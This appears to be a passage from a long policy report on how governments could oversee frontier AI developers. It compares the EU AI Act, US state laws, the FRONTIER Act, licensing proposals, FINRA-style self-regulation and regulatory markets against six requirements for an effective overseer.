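Abiri cites research showing that people are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, when the authority gives reasons they can understand. He recommends published rules for AI, a record of how they change, and short letters in plain language when a decision has serious consequences. He also wants an impartial "second look" on a published timetable, with the power to correct the rule as well as the individual decision. If the overseer gives no reasons for a refusal, nobody else can tell whether it considered the case carefully or was favouring a competitor.

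Developers can easily object when the overseer blocks a model, since they have lawyers and a clear financial loss. The people who would bear the risk of an approval will find it much harder to object. In 2024 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the FDA's rules on an abortion pill because the doctors who sued hadn't shown that the rules harmed them. Someone worried about a future pandemic would face the same obstacle in challenging an approval. An AI law should let outsiders petition the overseer to reconsider an approval, and it should set a deadline for an answer.

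### Who watches the overseer?

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good warning about trusting public bodies. From 2015, the predecessor of Services Australia used this automated scheme to demand money back from people on welfare. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights, so it billed many people who had worked irregularly and owed nothing. The government conceded in a 2019 court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later repaid hundreds of thousands of people.

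Courts could protect developers and the public in the same way if an overseer exceeded its powers. But judges rule only on the cases people bring, so legislatures and auditors have to look for other failures. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that the Australian National Audit Office had found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" that year. The agency agreed to all ten recommendations the audit office made to it, but two years later OpenAI's warning sat in the agency's inbox for almost 36 hours.

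The public knows about that delay because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and the broadcaster ABC News obtained the email. Without legislators and journalists who do this, an overseer could hide its mistakes as easily as a company can, and with more legal power behind it.

### One model from training to release

Take again the model that could help with either vaccines or biological weapons. The details below are invented.

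| Stage | What happens | What the overseer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer gives notice of the training run. The overseer makes it improve its security against theft before it starts. | Information; power to set conditions |
| During training | An unfinished version passes a threshold for weapons knowledge. The developer must report this within three days and keep the model offline. | A trigger agreed in advance |
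| Internal use | The company wants the model to help with its own research. Inspectors check the monitoring and allow this without internet access. | Information about internal models; power to set conditions |
| Testing | Government scientists run their own tests and find that persistent users can get past the safeguards. | Independent expertise and funding |
| Decision | The overseer lets vetted vaccine laboratories use the model but delays general release. It publishes its reasons without the dangerous details. | Power to delay; public reasons |
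| Objections | The company calls the delay excessive, and a biosecurity group says the vetting is too weak. A separate panel hears both within 30 days. | A way to contest the decision |
| After release | The developer fixes the safeguards and releases the model. A legislative committee later examines whether the overseer was too strict or too lenient, and anyone with a case can go to court. | Checks on the overseer |

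A developer would object that this procedure gives foreign rivals time to catch up. It does, but most models would fall below the threshold and so avoid the delay. The objection is strongest when a rival's government imposes no such rules, and only an agreement between governments could remove that problem.

### Where the requirements conflict

An overseer can't publish everything it learns, because a full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. But secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment. While the Medicare breach was still secret, the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publicise it "without mutual agreement". It was sensible to want the security hole closed first, but publicity could also have embarrassed his agency. The government later published its review's 18 recommendations but withheld the full report, apparently on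 national security grounds.

The overseer shouldn't decide alone what stays secret. A few legislators from different parties could read the full file, and a court could settle disputes about what to release. Secrecy should also expire. Details of a flaw may need to stay secret until someone has fixed it, but the fact that a breach occurred rarely needs to stay secret for long.

Delegating decisions to experts raises a different problem, because voters can't remove a scientist at an agency. Britain handles this fairly well with interest rates. The elected government sets an inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England decides what rate will meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. For AI, a legislature could likewise decide how much added risk to accept for which benefits, and leave experts to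 judge whether a particular model exceeds that limit.

The comparison is limited because statisticians can measure inflation every month, but nobody can measure the chance of an engineered pandemic nearly so well. The experts would have to make some value judgments while appearing to apply a technical standard. They should have to state those judgments openly, and the legislature should be able to overrule them by changing the law.

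Acting quickly also leaves less time to listen. An overseer could order an emergency halt first and hear objections afterwards, provided the order lapses after a few weeks unless the overseer publishes its evidence. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious debate. Britain's parliament passed its Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020 and required a vote every six months on keeping the temporary powers. The House of Commons renewed them each time.

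### What citizens' assemblies can add

Someone still has to tell the legislature how much risk people would accept for faster vaccines. Elections reveal this poorly because each voter chooses one candidate based on dozens of issues. A citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population, hears evidence and deliberates before making recommendations. If a public body sets it up, developers control neither the question nor the response.

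Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tried a smaller version in 2019. It and health researchers commissioned two five-day citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester. The jurors considered whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that they preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. They valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

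The regulator largely followed this advice. In guidance published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, it told organisations that the right explanation depends on context, including how urgent a decision is and how it affects people. But the guidance isn't binding, and the regulator didn't have to follow the juries. The juries also faced a much easier question than whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe, which would test any assembly's ability to reason about rare events.

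The German-speaking region of Belgium offers a stronger model. Since 2019 it has had a permanent citizens' council that sets topics for assemblies, and its parliament has to debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. A similar duty in AI policy would let an assembly propose the level of acceptable risk, while elected legislators kept the final decision and had to defend it. The assembly's advice would also make it much harder for legislators to claim they didn't know what people would choose after hearing the evidence.

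## Which laws and proposals meet those conditions?

No law in force in December 2026 meets all six requirements. European Union law comes closest, because it lets regulators inspect a model and press for its withdrawal. American states can make developers publish and report information, but they can't stop a release. Several bills would go further, but Congress has passed none of them.

In the table, a dash means no judgement, usually because the proposal is still too vague for one.

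| Arrangement | Information | Power to stop | Independent expertise | Speed | Contestability | Checks on the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly | After release | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes | In emergencies | Partly | Yes | Developers only | Yes |
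| Senate draft | Yes | Yes | – | – | Developers only | – |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim's board | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| American AI Security Act | Yes | Until a deadline | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Agency like the FDA | Yes | Yes | If funded | Slow | Partly | Yes |
| Body like FINRA | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with an agency above it |
| Regulatory market | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | Only with an agency above it |

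### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that sets out the details, such as deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting an incident, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

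The European Commission checks compliance through its AI Office. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, so refusing would usually be unprofitable.

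But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission will usually be dealing with a model the public already has. Withdrawing a model achieves little once people have downloaded copies. The duties also apply only when a developer puts a model on the European market, so they may not cover a model it uses only internally.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well it uses them. Its record under the EU's social media law suggests it won't be quick. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose a €120 million fine. It does answer to other institutions, since the EU's Court of Justice can cancel its fines and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission.

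### Three American states

California's SB 53 relies mostly on what developers report about themselves. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Every three months, it must send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in about every ten minutes. The law gives the state no right to send in inspectors, so the protection for employees who report dangers may be the law's most useful part.

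California will soon designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks. This should bring in some outside expertise, though Ramzanali and Lenhart say it goes only slightly further than self-reporting.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office to oversee developers, housed in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's amendments removed this ban, which was the closest New York came to having the power to stop a release.

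Illinois's SB 315 will add an outside check on developers through annual audits starting in 2028. But developers will hire their own auditors, as they do under the White House accord.

The legislators behind the three laws evidently see that those laws can't slow a developer down, because they have asked companies to slow down by agreement. After the reports on the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. In it, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to agree to pace their development until safety research caught up, and to let outsiders verify that they were doing so.

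### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the federal proposals. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give larger companies heavier duties. The thresholds in the table below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Representative Trahan's office. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers listed above it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
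|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report risks from internal use |
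| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

The auditor would check whether the company follows its own framework, and the verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. Both would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, far more access than any American state has now.

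The bill does well on speed. Its text would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after having good reason to believe one had occurred (Representative Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If that rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, almost four weeks before it told Australia. But OpenAI would have reported to the Under Secretary in Washington, so Australia would still have had to wait for someone to pass on the news.

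The bill is weaker on what happens after a verifier finds a problem. Suppose a verifier finds that persistent users can get past the safeguards on a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens. The verifier sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary on the same day. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. By day 30 the company must file its own report with the Under Secretary. The model can stay on sale the whole time. The penalties, of up to $1 million a day for each violation, cover failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or not responding to it, but they don't clearly cover responding that the verifier is wrong.

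A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, or about $900 million over three months. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, which matters because a developer that stood to gain $2 billion might otherwise accept the fines.

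The bill gives the government very few options between a $1 million fine for missing paperwork and an emergency shutdown. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of independent verification and strongly supports the bill, makes the same criticism. It wants the government to be able to push companies to fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

### What the verifier would decide

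The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The bill would largely let a private firm hired by the developer decide how much danger to accept for faster vaccines. Unlike the Bank of England's committee, the experts here would set the target as well as judge how to meet it. Congress could fix this fairly easily by requiring the Under Secretary to propose a risk limit and take public comments on it, and by giving itself the power to overrule that limit.

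Other parts of the bill also need work:

- The Under Secretary could raise the size thresholds but, unlike the EU's Commission, couldn't lower them. Only a new law could bring in a dangerous model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.
- The registration fee would cover only the cost of the register. The June draft that preceded the bill offered the federal AI testing centre $300 million over three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported, but the sponsors then put the centre in a separate bill.
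- Employees could report an incident confidentially but would have no protection from dismissal. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the June draft had protected them and calls the omission "odd".
- Journalists couldn't obtain the verifiers' unredacted reports through freedom-of-information requests. The Under Secretary could review a company's redactions, but only if an official asked.
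- The Under Secretary would have to review every incident report from a developer but could ignore reports from the public.

The bill would also take time to work. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after they issued the first licence. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and officials took all 180 days, nobody would have to hire a verifier before autumn 2028.

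As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their general laws and their rules on how people use AI. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue for penalties. That is a useful safeguard if the federal government doesn't want to enforce the law, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold.

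Besides letting stronger state laws stand, Trahan's revised version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico (Lau and colleagues). Her office hadn't released the full text by 29 November, as Broadband Breakfast noted, so the bill Congress debates in 2027 may differ quite a bit from the one it received in July.

### The Senate's drafts

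Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could also block a model's release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Another proposal in the talks would let the Secretary of Commerce ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable care, and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable", according to Ya Libnan's repost of its story, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

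A duty of care doesn't go out of date, because it requires a developer to take whatever precautions are reasonable at the time, and Congress needn't predict them. On its own, it works mainly after the harm, when a court decides what the company should have done. With auditors and a power to block releases, the Senate's version could come closer to the requirements than the FRONTIER Act does. But the negotiators hadn't published a text by mid-September, they disagreed about who should run the tests, and the measure would override some state laws too. The Senate left for its pre-election break without advancing it.

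Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, all Democrats, want a safety board in the Commerce Department with access to models before their release. Bill text published in July by Senator Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. It counts a model as frontier if the model performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, regardless of how much computing went into it. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model that the FRONTIER Act would miss, but a developer may not know whether its model counts until someone has tested it.

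### Licensing

A licensing law would make the developer wait for an agency's approval. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat just elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate frontier models before release. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a similar federal evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Under their plan, companies couldn't deploy an advanced system without complying with the programme, according to CircleID's *US senators push for federal oversight of advanced AI systems*.

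The most concrete bill of this kind is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check the model for dangerous hacking and weapons abilities. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains.

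This is nearly the same as the American drug law of 1960, under which a company could sell its drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market under that law by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, so a deadline can work if the reviewer is stubborn. But after thalidomide, Congress decided that drug safety shouldn't depend on having such a reviewer, and the same reasoning applies to a model that could help someone cause a pandemic. For less dangerous models, a deadline is a reasonable protection against an agency that never decides.

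The NSA has plenty of expertise in hacking, and its staff have the security clearances that most outside testers lack. It is also one of the most secretive parts of the US government, so it is a strange choice to make decisions that need to be justified publicly. The NSA could do the testing and a more open agency could make the decisions.

By contrast, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their models and explicitly rules out using this arrangement as a mandatory licence.

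### FINRA and the agency behind it

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. It works like this:

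1. Congress passes the securities laws, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA.
2. FINRA writes detailed rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, publishes them for comment and must approve most of them.
3. FINRA's staff inspect the firms and can fine, suspend or expel them.
4. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.
5. The SEC inspects FINRA itself, and can restrict its powers or remove its officers.

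FINRA does much more than enforce an industry's promises. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably can't make the final decision on who may stay in business. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official whom Ramzanali and Lenhart quote, concludes that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but can't replace one.

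AI has no equivalent of the SEC. If Congress created a FINRA for AI without one, the body would have to rely on its members' goodwill, roughly as the White House accord already does.

FINRA has a mixed record even though the SEC oversees it. The advocacy group Better Markets sees "little evidence" that it has policed brokers adequately. A 2009 review commissioned by FINRA found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud from at least five sources but had not investigated properly. The SEC, a public agency, had suspected Stanford for even longer and also failed to prevent the fraud.

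Capture would probably be a bigger danger in AI than in finance because the AI industry is so small. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and no single firm could cripple it by complaining or withholding money. A body with six members would find it hard to expel OpenAI. Such a body would need fees set by law, a board with a majority from outside the industry (as FINRA has), and an agency that can overrule it or take over a case.

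### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another way to use private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It would license private regulators that showed they could meet the target, and require every AI company to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the target, and any that failed to meet it would lose their licences.

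Private regulators could solve two problems that public overseers face. They can afford to hire specialists, and they can change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Fathom makes the same case for the FRONTIER Act, whose competing verifiers are the closest thing to a regulatory market in any federal bill.

But a company choosing its own regulator may want the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark would rely on the government to punish regulators whose clients miss the target. This should work for self-driving car accidents, which happen often enough to measure, but it works poorly for engineered pandemics, because a lax regulator could have a perfect record until the first one.

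An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how to keep private inspectors honest. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a random group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

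The FRONTIER Act includes one of these three measures, since the Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings. But developers would choose their own verifiers. The bill also gives a licensed verifier immunity from nearly all lawsuits if a model it assessed causes a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. Some immunity is understandable, because no insurer would cover a small firm for a pandemic. But Fathom's chief executive wants verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", and under this bill they would mainly risk losing their licence. Randomly assigning verifiers to developers would therefore matter even more, and it would cost little to organise because there are so few very large developers.

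### Does licensing protect the big companies?

The economic objection to licensing is that only large companies can afford it. If an application costs $20 million, Google will barely notice, but a start-up may give up.

Size thresholds address much of this. A company reaches the FRONTIER Act's top tier only after spending at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, so it can afford a verifier. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Licensing based on danger instead of size would be harder on a small company with a dangerous model, but that model could kill as many people as one of Google's.

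Small biotechnology firms still invent a large share of new American medicines, so strict drug approval hasn't shut them out. But many sell their drugs to bigger companies, partly because trials are so expensive. To limit this effect in AI, the agency could charge small applicants less and do some of the testing at public expense. It should also grant a licence to anyone who meets the safety standard, without capping the number, because city caps were the main reason taxi licences protected their owners.

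Weak federal rules can also protect large companies. Late in 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with legislators. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that it would have displaced state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay their own evaluators. Its threshold for blocking a model was so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic had been publicly asking for more than this, and after the leak it promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Legislators should remember this when a company offers to help draft a bill, even if that company sincerely wants regulation.

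### What if the government abuses the power?

The Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic is a reason to worry about letting a president's appointees switch off AI models. A Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model of a company that had criticised the president and call it a safety measure. Even a short suspension would seriously damage the company when its competitors are only a few months behind.

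The best reply is that presidents already have such powers, with fewer limits. In August 2026 five Democratic senators complained about the "ad hoc and unpredictable" way the administration had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked it to work with Congress on a law. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported their warning that customers who feared sudden interruptions might switch to Chinese models.

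The FRONTIER Act would restrain the government as well as the companies. A provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could extend it only by making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would get a copy of every order. None of these safeguards applied when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June.

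The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But a president who wanted to avoid the hearing could cite a different reason, such as foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and use export controls as before. Congress would need to prevent that too, or at least require the government to publish its reasons for doing so.

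An administration can also abuse its power by doing nothing. In September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier's warning would go to one of his cabinet secretaries, who would only have to consider it. Nobody could make the secretary act, and the people at risk would have no right to a hearing. A better law would require the secretary to publish an answer to every such warning within a few days, and let a state attorney general ask a court to order an answer.

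Congress could also give the decision to a commission whose members come from both parties and serve fixed terms. But the Supreme Court has recently narrowed Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal. An American overseer is therefore likely to depend more than a European one on courts, states and congressional committees for its independence.

### What the new Congress might do

Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but they haven't agreed on a bill. Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October under which independent auditors would have to verify that a model met federal safeguards before its release. Government and outside experts would also test models continuously, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Her framework is much closer to the six requirements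 than anything Congress has passed, but it is still only an outline.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI. Some Democrats set to lead existing committees are lobbying against one because it would take work away from them.

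Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. That is a lot, but AI safety has support in both parties, and Congress can attach a measure to a bill it must pass anyway. In December 2020, Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it didn't repeal a legal protection for social media companies. Congress overrode him nine days later.
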